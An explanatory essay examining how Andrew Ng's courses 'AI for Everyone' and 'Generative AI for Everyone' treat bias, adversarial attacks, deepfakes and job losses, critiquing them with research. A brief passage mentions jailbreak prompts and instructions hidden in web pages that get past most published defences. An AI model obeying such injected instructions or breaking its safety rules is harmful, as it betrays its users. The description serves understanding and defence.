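# How Andrew Ng's courses "AI for Everyone" and "Generative AI for Everyone" present AI risks

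## What are the two courses, and how many people do they reach?

"AI for Everyone" and "Generative AI for Everyone" are online courses in which the computer scientist Andrew Ng explains artificial intelligence to people who do not program. His company DeepLearning.AI publishes them, mainly through Coursera, an online course platform he co-founded. The first appeared in 2019 and the second in 2023. Both courses mostly teach what AI can do and how an organisation might use it, but they close with lessons on AI and society. In these lessons, Ng gives his view of biased systems, lost jobs and the fear that machines will one day match people and take over.

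Open Culture's *Artificial Intelligence for Everyone* (2019), which announced the first course, introduced Ng as a Stanford professor who had moved from Coursera to become chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He had earlier started and led Google Brain, the team that helped Google adopt modern AI. The host of a Stanford talk said that about eight million people had taken an AI class from Ng, according to a transcript on Readwise.

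### "AI for Everyone"

Ng announced *AI for Everyone* on Coursera's blog, promising it for early 2019, and it was available by March of that year. It has four weeks, called "What is AI?", "Building AI Projects", "Building AI in Your Company" and "AI and Society". DeepLearning.AI's course page lists a total length of 6 hours 54 minutes. More than a third of that is quizzes and reading, and the remaining 4 hours 23 minutes or so is Ng talking.

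Coursera's page for *AI For Everyone* recommends the course to companies that want to get better at using AI, especially to their non-technical staff. DeepLearning.AI suggests that engineers ask their manager or chief executive to take it. Coursera lists six things the course will teach, the last of which is how to navigate ethical and societal discussions about AI.

In the opening lesson, Ng tells learners that the course will leave them "more knowledgeable and better qualified than even the CEOs of most large companies" in their understanding of AI, which is a strong claim for a course with an afternoon of video. He also hopes they will go on to lead others through the same questions, so he expects what he teaches about risk to reach people who don't enrol.

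### "Generative AI for Everyone"

The 2023 course came out after ChatGPT, and Coursera displays learner reviews of it from as early as 1 November 2023. In the launch announcement, Zawya's *DeepLearning.AI and Coursera launch Generative AI for Everyone*, Coursera presented it as a beginner's course that would help people through a "profound shift". Ng wrote in a letter to his readers, *Everyone Can Benefit From Generative AI Skills*, that he had made the course accessible to non-technical professionals partly to help their technical colleagues. In earlier waves of technology, he said, the gap in understanding between the two groups had hindered adoption.

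*Generative AI for Everyone* runs for three weeks and has about 3 hours 19 minutes of video. Ng explains how generative AI works and how to write prompts in the first week, how to build software with it in the second, and what it means for business and society in the third. According to the course's Coursera page, learners will come away with a grasp of what the technology can and cannot do, the ability to think through a project from conception to launch, and knowledge of the opportunities and risks for individuals, businesses and society. Because risk is among these main aims, it is more surprising that it gets only about a tenth of the video.

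### The terms Ng uses

Ng begins "AI for Everyone" by splitting AI into two ideas. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is AI that does one thing, such as a smart speaker, a self-driving car or a web search. He calls these systems "one-trick ponies" but says the right trick can be very valuable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the goal of building AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, or perhaps more. He argues that fast progress in ANI misleads people into thinking AGI is close.

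When Ng revised the course, he added generative AI, meaning AI that can produce high-quality text, images and audio. He describes it as "a bit more general purpose" than the one-trick ponies of ANI, since ChatGPT alone can edit copy, brainstorm and summarise. It fits awkwardly into his original scheme, because he lists it next to ANI without clearly classing it as ANI.

The 2023 course is largely about large language models (LLMs), a kind of generative AI. LLMs, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learn from a great deal of text to predict the next word, and can then write and answer questions.

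### Two editions of "AI for Everyone"

People who enrol in "AI for Everyone" today get a revised edition. A user of the Chinese site cnblogs posted a full transcript of the original in April 2019 as *[C1] Andrew Ng - AI For Everyone*. In that edition Ng opened with an estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, that AI would create an additional $13 trillion of value a year by 2030. In the new opening, which DeepLearning.AI has transcribed on a page headed *Quick Guide & Tips*, he gives a range of $13 to 22 trillion, with $3 to 4 trillion of it from generative AI. He says the course will concentrate on more mature methods because most of the value comes from other kinds of AI. The main one is supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples to turn an input (an email) into an output (spam or not spam). He also softened his wording on how little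 progress researchers have made towards AGI.

DeepLearning.AI does not seem to have announced the revision, but Ng's examples suggest when he recorded the new opening. He mentions ChatGPT and something that the transcript spells "Bot", almost certainly Bard, the chatbot that Google launched in March 2023 and renamed Gemini in February 2024, so he probably recorded it between those months. The company's outline of the course, *AI for Everyone* (2025), lists a release date of 27 June 2025. But its outline of the 2023 course, *Generative AI for Everyone* (2025), lists 1 April 2025, well over a year after that course came out. These seem to be the dates when DeepLearning.AI put the courses on its current platform.

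Most of the material on risk is in Week 4, and the lesson lengths suggest that Ng did not revise it. The 2019 transcript gives each length in whole minutes, apparently rounded down, and DeepLearning.AI now lists them to the second.

| Lesson | 2019 edition | Revised edition |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 Introduction | 7 min | 8 min 30 s |
| Machine Learning (Week 1) | 6 min | 8 min 46 s |
| Week 4 Introduction | 2 min | 2 min 30 s |
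| A realistic view of AI | 7 min | 7 min 26 s |
| Discrimination / Bias | 9 min | 9 min 24 s |
| Adversarial attacks on AI | 7 min | 7 min 55 s |
| Adverse uses of AI | 4 min | 4 min 4 s |
| AI and developing economies | 7 min | 7 min 18 s |
| AI and jobs | 7 min | 8 min 3 s |
| Conclusion | 3 min | 3 min 45 s |

Even allowing for rounding, the Week 1 introduction grew by at least half a minute and "Machine Learning" by more than a minute and a half. In Week 4, seven of the eight lessons match to the minute, and "AI and jobs" may have grown by only a few seconds. Ng could have replaced a sentence here or there, but he probably kept the old Week 4 recordings, since eight new ones would be unlikely to match their lengths so closely. If he did keep them, a learner in 2026 hears about ChatGPT in the first lesson and, three weeks later, hears an account of AI's harms that Ng recorded almost four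 years before ChatGPT existed.

### How much of the teaching is about risk

Week 4 takes up 3,025 of the 15,781 seconds of video in "AI for Everyone", or 19%. Reviewers at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute praised Ng for giving 25% of the course to AI's effects on society, which is correct if measured in weeks. The share about risk is smaller than 19%, because Week 4 includes an introduction, a conclusion and a largely hopeful lesson on developing economies. The other five lessons (the realistic view, bias, attacks, adverse uses and jobs) last 2,212 seconds, or 14% of the course's video.

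The 2023 course has three separate lessons that deal with risk: "Concerns about AI" (724 seconds), "Artificial General Intelligence" (235 seconds) and "Responsible AI" (282 seconds). Together they take up 1,241 of the course's 11,952 seconds, or 10%. That is just under 21 minutes, of which the AGI lesson takes less than four.

The size of the gap between the two courses depends on whether lessons about jobs count as coverage of risk. Ng treats automation in the 2023 course mainly as a business matter, in "Task analysis of jobs", "Additional job analysis examples" and "Automation potential across sectors". Including these lessons, which total 1,192 seconds, doubles the share of the course spent on risk to 20%. They belong in a measure of how much learners hear about work that AI may automate, but they fit poorly in a measure of how much time Ng spends on harm, because a manager could watch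 them as a guide to saving money.

The placement of the lessons on risk may matter as much as their length. Both courses put nearly all of them in the final week, so people who quit early miss them. The exception is the first lesson of "AI for Everyone", in which Ng says that AGI is far off and that people shouldn't worry unduly about it. More people have probably heard this than anything else he teaches about risk.

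### Enrolment

Coursera prints a running total on each course's page. Stored copies of those pages, together with the 2023 launch announcement, give a rough history.

| Source and date | "AI for Everyone" | "Generative AI for Everyone" |
|---|---|---|
| Zawya, late 2023 | over 1 million | just launched |
| Coursera, May 2024 | 1,271,453 | |
| Coursera, June 2024 | | 270,240 |
| Coursera, late November 2025 | | 726,590 |
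| Coursera, about 1 December 2025 | 2,271,986 | |
| Coursera, March 2026 | | 772,750 |
| Coursera, June 2026 | | 806,196 |
| Coursera, August 2026 | 2,627,078 | |

"AI for Everyone" is the older course but still attracts more learners, with about 41,000 new enrolments a month since the end of 2025, compared with roughly 12,000 for "Generative AI for Everyone". More than half of its enrolments came after May 2024, by which time Ng had very probably revised the opening. Most people who signed up for the course and its Week 4 lessons therefore did so after chatbots had come into wide use.

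Employers, universities and at least one government send people to the courses. The June 2024 copy of the page for the 2023 course has the line "Sponsored by Accenture", the consulting firm, and the March 2026 copy lists Pega, a software company, as providing access. A copy of the "AI for Everyone" page lists the sponsor as Barbados NTI, the country's National Transformation Initiative. The University of Oregon's help-page entry *Generative AI for Everyone* refers staff and students to the 2023 course. None of these pages shows how many people took up the offer or whether anyone was required to.

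### Completion, ratings and what learners believe

The 3.4 million combined enrolments include people who signed up but never finished or even started, and a person who joined both courses counts twice. Most people who enrol in open online courses do not finish them. Neither Coursera nor DeepLearning.AI appears to publish completion figures for these two, so the number of people who reached the lessons on risk is unknown and could be a small fraction of the enrolments. However, Coursera's totals presumably leave out people who watch the courses on DeepLearning.AI's own platform.

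Most learners who rate the courses like them very much. On Coursera, 82% of the reviews of "AI for Everyone" give five stars and fewer than 1% give one or two. As of March 2026, 84% of the reviews of the 2023 course, "Generative AI for Everyone", gave five stars. But the first course's 53,301 reviews equal about 2% of its enrolments and the second's 5,107 equal 0.6%, and people who disliked a course enough to leave may not have rated it. A beginner also would not be able to judge whether a forecast about AGI or jobs was good.

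There seems to be no published study of how either course changes what learners believe about AI risk, so claims that Ng's lessons have calmed the public, or made it complacent, are guesses. A useful study would ask learners before and after the course how likely they think various harms are, and ask the same questions of a similar group who had not taken it. Coursera already has a one-minute intake survey at the start of "AI for Everyone", so part of what such a study needs is in place.

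### Ng's commercial interests

Ng makes money from AI and from teaching it. DeepLearning.AI sells subscriptions, and Coursera, whose board he has chaired, sells certificates for his courses. He also leads AI Fund, which builds and backs start-ups, and founded Landing AI, which sells computer-vision software. He stands to gain when businesses adopt AI and to lose if public alarm or strict regulation slows adoption, although worry about jobs may well lead more people to buy courses.

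Ng's business interests are a reason to check his forecasts against evidence from people who do not share those interests. They don't make his views on risk wrong, and he has decades of experience in the field. The overlap between his advice and his business is easiest to see in the 2019 lesson on jobs, where he recommends lifelong learning and mentions online courses as a way into AI. This may be good advice, but his companies also sell online courses.

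## What do the courses teach about bias, attacks and misuse?

The longest lesson in the last week of *AI for Everyone* is about bias. Ng opens it with a puzzle about words and works through it with numbers, which is unusual for a non-technical course and lets learners check it.

### The word-embedding example

Software can't do arithmetic on words, so researchers give each word a list of numbers, called a word embedding, that reflects how people use it in text. Words with similar uses get similar numbers. Ng uses only two numbers per word so that he can plot them on a chart. He puts "man" at (1,1), "computer programmer" at (3,2) and "woman" at (2,3), and asks: man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?

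Going from "man" to "computer programmer" takes two steps to the right and one step up. The same steps from "woman" end at (4,4):

(3,2) − (1,1) + (2,3) = (4,4)

On Ng's chart, the word at (4,4) is "homemaker". Researchers took the method seriously because it gives sensible answers to other analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". Ng calls the "homemaker" answer unfortunate and attributes it to the way people use these words on the internet.

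*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reported the original result. Its main embedding had 300 numbers per word and came from Google News articles, so even professional journalists' writing contained the stereotypes. The researchers also had a program generate 150 pairs of words that differed in roughly the way "she" differs from "he", and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each pair. At least half the workers saw a stereotype in 29 of the pairs, such as nurse and surgeon, and a gender-appropriate analogy in 72, such as queen and king.

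Ng says that researchers found a few numbers that correspond to the bias, and that setting them to zero reduces it significantly, though he admits that he is simplifying. This would not work on his own chart, because "man" and "woman" differ in both numbers and neither number stands for gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a direction. On the chart, the direction from "man" to "woman" is (1,2), and the part of "computer programmer" that lies along it is (1.4, 2.8). Subtracting that part leaves (1.6, −0.8). For "homemaker" the part to subtract is (2.4, 4.8), which also leaves (1.6, −0.8). The two words end up with the same numbers because, with only two numbers each, they differed only along the gender direction. With 300 numbers, their other differences would remain.

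In the real embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated the gender direction from ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", then removed it from words that are not gendered by definition. The share of stereotyped analogies fell from 19% to 6%, and the embedding scored about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning. By this measure, Ng's summary is therefore fair.

### What the critics found

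Ng says that a less biased system would have answered "computer programmer", but the software could not give that answer because the standard method excludes words that appear in the question. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain in an appendix that it does so because one of those words is often the closest to the calculated point. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed this rule and ran the same questions on the Google News embedding.

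| Question | Answer with the rule | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

So "homemaker" was the best answer left after the software had excluded the one Ng wanted. Much of the method's apparent success also depends on this rule. Without it, accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program gives answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king".

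Nissim and colleagues stress that embeddings do contain human biases, but that analogies are a poor way to find them. The 2016 paper contains better evidence of bias. The occupations closest to "she" in the embedding include homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those closest to "he" include philosopher, captain and architect. This comparison doesn't depend on an analogy or on a rule about which words can be answers. It would have been a sounder example for the course and no harder to explain.

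A more serious problem is that the bias can still be detected after the correction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and had a program sort their corrected versions into two groups, without giving it any information about gender. The groups matched the words' original gender bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the correction and 50% for guesswork. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so its original bias could be inferred from its neighbours. A program that screens CVs could pick up the same pattern even if the CVs contained no words for a man or a woman.

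Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the correction mostly hides the bias. Their paper came out in March 2019, around when the course did, so Ng can hardly be faulted for leaving it out of the first edition. But people who enrol today probably still get the 2019 recording and hear that setting a few numbers to zero greatly reduces the bias.

### Hiring, faces and loans

Ng then describes systems that affect people directly. A company built a hiring tool, found that it discriminated against women and shut it down. Some face recognition systems work better on light-skinned people, which can do harm if the police use them in criminal investigations. Some loan approval systems quoted members of ethnic minorities higher interest rates. He also asks learners to imagine an eight-year-old girl who searches for pictures of chief executives and finds nobody who looks like her.

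Besides the technical correction, he recommends training on data that includes all the groups concerned, auditing systems regularly and hiring diverse teams, whose members may spot different problems. Audits look like the most dependable of these remedies because they measure a system's errors directly, such as how often it misidentifies dark-skinned and light-skinned faces. Gonen and Goldberg's result is a good reason to audit even after a technical fix appears to have worked. More inclusive data should help with face recognition, where the problem is often too few examples of some groups. It would help less with hiring if the company's past decisions were unfair, since the system would learn from more of those decisions.

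Ng ends the lesson optimistically, saying that people now have better ideas for reducing bias in AI than in humans. He argues that a system that learns from people starts out about as biased as they are, and that engineers can then reduce the bias. The argument has some merit. To test a loan system for bias, an auditor can submit the same application a thousand times with only the name changed, which would be impractical with a bank manager.

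Ng's starting point is less certain than he suggests, though. Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that software can amplify the bias it picks up. In their example, a search for computer science students would rank John's page above Mary's because the word embedding puts male names closer to computing. Readers would then see fewer women in the field, and the gap would grow. One biased system can also make decisions for many employers or banks at once, so even a small bias could do more damage than one prejudiced manager.

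### RLHF and the sentence about the CEO

By 2023 Ng was teaching about LLMs, and he updated his examples. In the first week of the new course, an LLM continues a sentence about a surgeon with "his" car keys and one about a nurse with "her" phone. *Generative AI and Business*, the slides for the final week, gives a simpler example, "The ___ was a CEO", which many models would fill in with "man" after their initial training. Ng's remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which he explains in two steps.

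First, people score a range of answers from 1 to 5. On the slide, "man" and "woman" each get 5, while "airplane" and a string of symbols standing for a slur get 1. Human scores are expensive, so engineers use them to train a second system, the reward model, to predict the score a person would give. This is ordinary supervised learning. In the second step, the LLM produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

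Ng's short account of RLHF is clear and accurate, but his example doesn't show how it would reduce bias. "Man" and "woman" both deserve a 5, because neither answer is wrong on its own. The bias is in how often the model chooses each. A model that always answered "man" would average 5, the same as one that split its answers evenly between the two. Training on these scores would remove the airplane answers and the slurs but could leave the bias unchanged.

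A slide from a University of Edinburgh lecture has a version that avoids the difficulty, because a rater can mark a single answer as wrong and RLHF can use that rating. The prompt says that hiring should not depend on gender, then asks whether Amy or Adam should be CEO. GPT-3, an LLM from before ChatGPT, chose Adam. The human answer was neither, since nothing is known about their experience.

Ng also claims that RLHF has made LLMs much less likely to show bias by gender, race or religion, and that the problem continues to shrink. He is probably right about open bias, which appears when someone asks a model directly what it thinks of a group, but researchers have found plenty of covert bias. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models matching texts in African American English and standard American English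 and asked about the writers. The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, though they described Black people favourably when asked openly. Training on human feedback could widen this gap between open and covert bias.

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted tests that psychologists use on people who deny being prejudiced. They gave the tests to eight models trained to avoid bias and found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

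*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) examines a related inconsistency with a test very similar to Ng's surgeon example. The model is told that a man and a woman have each performed surgery, and is asked whether either is more likely to be a doctor. Separately, it rates a person who has said that the woman is less likely to be one, on scales that include accuracy and fairness. The hypocrisy lies in making a judgement and then condemning someone else for it, which would not show up if the model were asked only for its opinion of prejudice.

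RLHF therefore seems to have a weakness similar to that of the word-embedding correction. It reduces the bias that raters can see, and Ng's claim of steady progress holds mainly for that kind of bias. An employer who uses an LLM to sort applications should worry more about the bias that raters miss.

### Explainability and adversarial attacks

The 2019 edition also covers another weakness, that many AI systems can't explain their decisions. Ng shows a chest X-ray in which a system has detected a collapsed right lung. A heat map of the areas that influenced the diagnosis highlights that lung, which he finds somewhat reassuring. He adds that people are not good at explaining their decisions either, and would struggle to say how they recognise a coffee mug. In his experience, teams can often produce an explanation good enough for the system to go into use.

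A heat map shows where in the image the system found useful information, but not how the system interpreted it. If many of the patients in the training data already had a chest tube to treat the collapsed lung, the system could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. The heat map would still highlight the correct side, but the system would miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

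The other weakness is the adversarial attack, in which someone deliberately alters an input so that the system gets it wrong. Ng gives the example of a hummingbird photo that a system labels as a hammer after changes almost invisible to people. His other examples involve physical objects. Patterned glasses from Carnegie Mellon University cause a system to identify the man wearing them as the actress Milla Jovovich, and a few stickers keep a vision system from recognising a stop sign. Researchers at Google designed a sticker that makes a system label a banana as a toaster, and published it so that anyone could print a copy.

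Ng says the risk of attack depends on what an AI system is used for. Spammers and fraudsters have strong reasons to try to fool the systems that detect them, but nobody has much reason to fool one that checks mugs for scratches. Defences exist, but they can slow a system down, and he says researchers are far from having ones good enough for every important use.

This part of the course has aged well. Attackers now mostly target LLMs, and they do it with text. They write prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, or hide instructions in a web page that it will read. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against such attacks and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

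### Deepfakes, surveillance and the spam argument

Ng begins his lesson on what he calls adverse uses with deepfakes, which are synthetic videos of people doing or saying things they never did. He shows one of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed made and openly labelled as fake. He says someone could use the same method to harm a person, and that a fake can spread around the world before the truth can catch up. He also warns about oppressive governments that use AI to watch their citizens, and about machine-written comments on products and politics.

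Ng remains optimistic about all of these, by analogy with spam. Far more people want spam filters to work than want spam to get through, so the defenders have more resources, and society is better off when they win. He expects a long contest in which "the side of good will prevail" if the AI community puts in years of work.

Spam filtering has succeeded because a handful of large email providers stand between spammers and almost everybody's inbox. These providers see millions of copies of the same message, and they lose customers if they let it through. The occasional missed message also does little harm. These conditions often don't hold for deepfakes. A criminal who imitates a company's finance director on a video call needs to fool only one employee once, and there may be no filter on the call.

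The argument fails for surveillance, because the oppressive government is the side with more money and staff. Ng himself mentions such governments less than two minutes before he extends the spam comparison to "all of these issues".

Politics does not fit well either. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns, released an advertisement with AI-generated footage of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, speaking a real quotation that he had given to a print reporter. The advertisement came from a major party, not a fringe group of spammers, and the party's opponents have the same tools and the same reason to use them. If both sides gain from making fakes, the number of people who would prefer an honest campaign is a poor guide to how many fakes there will be.

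Sometimes the company that should be preventing misuse supplies the tool for it. In January 2026, users of the social network X were making sexualised pictures of real women with its built-in chatbot, Grok. The company restricted the feature only after regulators in several countries intervened.

Ng relies partly on deepfake detection, which has also struggled. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. The detectors scored 45 to 50% lower on a standard performance measure than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

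Fraud is the area Ng knows best. He has led anti-fraud teams and describes the work as "total war". The US Federal Trade Commission reported that consumers lost more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than the year before. The number of reports hardly changed, but the share of people reporting fraud who lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Although these figures cover all fraud and nobody knows how much of the rise is due to AI, they make it hard to say that the defenders were making progress.

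Ng could reply that he was talking about the long run, and that prevailing over spam never meant eliminating it. If he only means that society will keep these abuses at a tolerable level, he may be right. But that would be little comfort to someone whose face is in the video, and "the side of good will prevail" sounds like a bigger promise.

### What changed in the 2023 course

The main lesson on harm in the newer course, *Generative AI for Everyone*, is "Concerns about AI". It covers biased output, lost jobs and human extinction, but has no part on deepfakes or disinformation, even though generative AI has made fakes much cheaper to produce. No lesson title in the course mentions deepfakes, disinformation or adversarial attacks. The lesson *image generation (optional)* opens with the fact that a single prompt can produce a beautiful picture of a person who never existed, which Ng presented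 in 2023 as part of the excitement.

Ng added some useful material in "Generative AI for Everyone". In the first week he warns that LLMs make things up in a confident tone, and he describes a lawyer who was punished for filing court papers full of invented cases. For most office workers this is probably a more pressing danger than a doctored stop sign. He also says that some LLMs will explain how to do harmful or illegal things, but that the large providers have made this much harder. This presents misuse as mostly a problem for the companies that build the models, whereas the 2019 lesson treated it as a struggle that also involves governments and the public.

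The lesson "Responsible AI" comes closest to filling the gap. Ng's slides list five headings:

- Fairness: AI should not perpetuate or amplify biases.
- Transparency: the people affected should be able to understand AI systems and their decisions.
- Privacy: organisations should protect users' data and keep it confidential.
- Security: they should guard AI systems against malicious attacks.
- Ethical use: they should use AI for beneficial purposes.

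Few people would object to any of these, which limits their use as guidance. The last is close to a circular definition of ethical use. The slides also don't mention that the headings can conflict. To find out whether a hiring system treats ethnic groups fairly, for example, an employer needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which many applicants would rather keep private.

The next three tips are more practical. They are building a culture in which staff can debate ethical questions, brainstorming how a project could go wrong, and working with a diverse team that considers the views of everyone with a stake in the result. The brainstorming tip is the best because a team can act on it immediately. It works better if the team starts with some examples of failures, and the older course has examples for attacks and deepfakes.

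## What do the courses say will happen to jobs, and how has it held up?

In the 2019 edition of *AI for Everyone*, Ng calls AI "automation on steroids" and admits that nobody knows for certain how many jobs it will displace. He quotes a McKinsey Global Institute estimate of 400 to 800 million jobs worldwide by 2030. For the United States alone, he quotes estimates of 16 million by 2030 from PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, and 80 million by 2035 from the Bank of England. People who enrol today probably still hear these numbers.

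### Checking the 2019 figures

Ng quotes McKinsey correctly but leaves out the lowest estimate. In *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), automation displaced 400 million workers in the middle scenario, 800 million in the fastest and almost none in the slowest. Ng adds that, according to the same report, AI may create more jobs than it displaces. *AI and Jobs*, a set of notes that seems to follow this lesson, puts the number of new jobs at 555 to 890 million. But McKinsey expected most of those jobs to come from rising incomes, care for older people and investment in buildings and energy, and only 20 to 50 million from spending on technology.

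The PwC figure looks like a mistake. PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017) put 38% of US jobs at potentially high risk of automation by the early 2030s. MIT Technology Review's *Every study we could find on what automation will do to jobs* (2018) converted that share into about 58 million jobs, more than three times the 16 million on Ng's slide. Whoever made the slide may have taken the 16 million from McKinsey and credited it to PwC by mistake. According to *A third of US workers to lose jobs by 2030*, the McKinsey study found that 16 to 54 million American workers might need a new job.

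The 80 million figure comes from *Labour's share* (Haldane, 2015), a speech to trade unionists by Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's chief economist. He multiplied the number of people in each occupation by an estimated probability that machines could take it over in the next few decades. He called the result a "broad brush" estimate of jobs "potentially automatable", and warned that such projections might be far too pessimistic. The 2035 date comes from MIT Technology Review's table.

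Ng says "displaced" for all three, but PwC and Haldane estimated what machines might be able to do, and employers may have good reasons not to use them. In its 2018 follow-up, *Will robots really steal our jobs?*, PwC expected new jobs to broadly offset the losses in the long run. Later that year, Hawksworth and Fertig (2018) estimated for PwC in *UK Economic Outlook* that Britain would lose about 20% of its existing jobs over 20 years and gain about as many new ones.

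The results also depend heavily on the method. Frey and Osborne, two Oxford researchers, gave each occupation a single probability and found 47% of US jobs at high risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers do and found 9%. PwC used the same survey of workers as Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn but changed the algorithm and found 38%. A learner who hears only that estimates vary would not know that a change of method can make this much difference.

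So far, nothing on the scale of the larger forecasts has happened. The United States had roughly eight million more payroll jobs at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2019. That total doesn't show how many people lost work to machines and found other work, and 2030 is still four years away. But forecasters have become more cautious. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* cites a projection that AI will displace 6 to 7% of the workforce.

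### Ng's remedies

Ng's first remedy is a conditional basic income. The state would support unemployed people who are able to learn, as long as they keep studying. He thinks this would improve their chances of getting back to work and paying tax. He told the McKinsey Global Institute that he prefers it to an unconditional payment because there is "something in the dignity of work".

It would also be much cheaper. Quartz estimates that giving everyone in the United States $10,000 a year would cost $3 trillion, whereas the same payment to seven million unemployed people would cost $70 billion. PwC suggested a similar scheme in 2018, but would also let people qualify by caring for someone or doing other socially valuable activities. That seems wiser than accepting only study, because a 60-year-old who looks after a parent may have little use for another course. Retraining also helps only if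 people can get a job afterwards, and Ng doesn't explain how the state would know which jobs will be available.

Ng recommends lifelong learning for everybody else, since four years of college is no longer enough for a 40-year career. His advice to those who want to work in AI is "your area plus AI". When a young radiologist asked him whether to quit and retrain in AI, Ng said no, because someone who knew radiology and learned some AI would be better placed than most people to combine the two. This is good advice for people who already have an area, but it is less useful to school-leavers, who don't have one yet.

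### The lower rungs of the ladder

Ng also worries about developing economies. Many countries grew richer by climbing what he describes as a ladder, from exporting crops to sewing clothes, then to making plastic parts, electronics and perhaps cars. AI could automate the lower rungs before poorer countries have used them. He hopes AI can also provide a "trampoline" that lets these countries skip rungs, as many skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones. He advises governments to apply AI to industries where their country is already strong, such as coffee, rather than build another search engine.

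The worry is more convincing than the hope, because clothing factories gave work to millions of people with little schooling, while a mobile network mostly gives them a better service. Ng's ladder also leaves out office work done for foreign companies. Call centres and similar businesses employ more than a million people in the Philippines, and their work is much more exposed to LLMs than a garment factory's is.

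### Splitting a job into tasks

In the 2019 lesson, Ng briefly explains that researchers estimate job losses by splitting jobs into tasks. His 2023 course, "Generative AI for Everyone", presents this as a method that learners can use themselves. According to *Generative AI Influence*, a learner's detailed notes on the course, Ng credits the method to Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock. In his slides, Ng sums it up as "AI doesn't automate jobs. It automates tasks", and he rates each task by its potential for generative AI.

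| Job | Task | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answer phone calls | Low |
| | Answer chat queries | High |
| | Check the status of orders | Medium |
| | Keep records of conversations | High |
| | Assess whether complaints are accurate | Low |
| Programming | Write code | Medium |
| | Write documentation | High |
| | Respond to users' support requests | Medium |
| | Review other people's code | Low |
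| | Gather requirements | Low |

The rating combines business value with technical feasibility. To judge value, a manager asks how much time the task takes and whether doing it faster, more cheaply or more consistently would matter. To judge feasibility, Ng suggests asking whether a fresh college graduate could do the task by following the instructions in a prompt. Anyone unsure can try the task on an LLM.

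Ng also distinguishes augmentation, in which AI helps a person with a task, from automation, in which it does the task alone. For example, an LLM that drafts a reply for a customer service agent to approve is augmentation, while one that transcribes and summarises every call by itself is automation. He expects businesses to start with augmentation for some tasks and move gradually towards automation as they come to trust the output. So if AI only assists people in a job today, that is weak evidence that it will still only assist them in five years.

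The slogan about tasks doesn't rule out job losses. If ten people in a support team each spend 40% of their time on chats and records, and software takes over both, six people can do the remaining work. AI has not automated any whole job, but four people may lose theirs unless the company finds more for the team to do. Ng believes companies usually will, because there is a limit to how much they can save but not to how much they can grow.

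Ng's ratings for programming tasks are now out of date. He warned learners not to fixate on a job's "iconic" task, such as writing code or arguing in court, because AI may be more useful for other tasks. In programming, however, the iconic task turned out to be the biggest use of AI. Coding agents now write, run and correct whole programs, and companies routinely use AI to review code, which Ng had rated low. He can't be blamed for missing this in 2023, and his method still works, since anyone can redo the table. But a manager who copies his ratings today will badly underestimate what AI can do.

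### Which workers are exposed?

The two courses make nearly opposite predictions about jobs. In the 2019 edition, Ng cites the OECD, an intergovernmental body, and says that routine, repetitive work is easiest to automate. This was the usual view at the time. Haldane found that the workers most at risk tended to have the lowest wages, and PwC estimated the risk of automation in Britain at 46% for people with the least education and 12% for graduates.

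A slide in the 2023 course reads that generative AI "will impact higher-paid jobs more", and shows a chart from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) in which exposure rises with pay. The researchers counted a task as exposed if an LLM, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. They estimated that about 19% of American workers had at least half their tasks exposed. They did not try to separate augmentation from automation, so a highly exposed lawyer might earn more or lose their job.

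Another slide uses McKinsey's figures to rank sectors, with teachers and trainers at the top on 39 and office support well below on 21. These figures are the percentage points that generative AI adds to the share of work other technology could already automate. McKinsey's total rose from 15% to 54% for teachers and trainers, and from 66% to 87% for office support. Learners could easily miss that office workers remain far more exposed overall.

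### The radiologists

In the 2023 course, Ng's main evidence against mass job loss is a failed forecast. In 2016 his friend Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Ng replies that more than five years have passed and none of his radiologist friends has lost a job to AI.

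Stronger evidence than his friends' careers supports the same conclusion. Mousa (2025) reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. Average pay had reached $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

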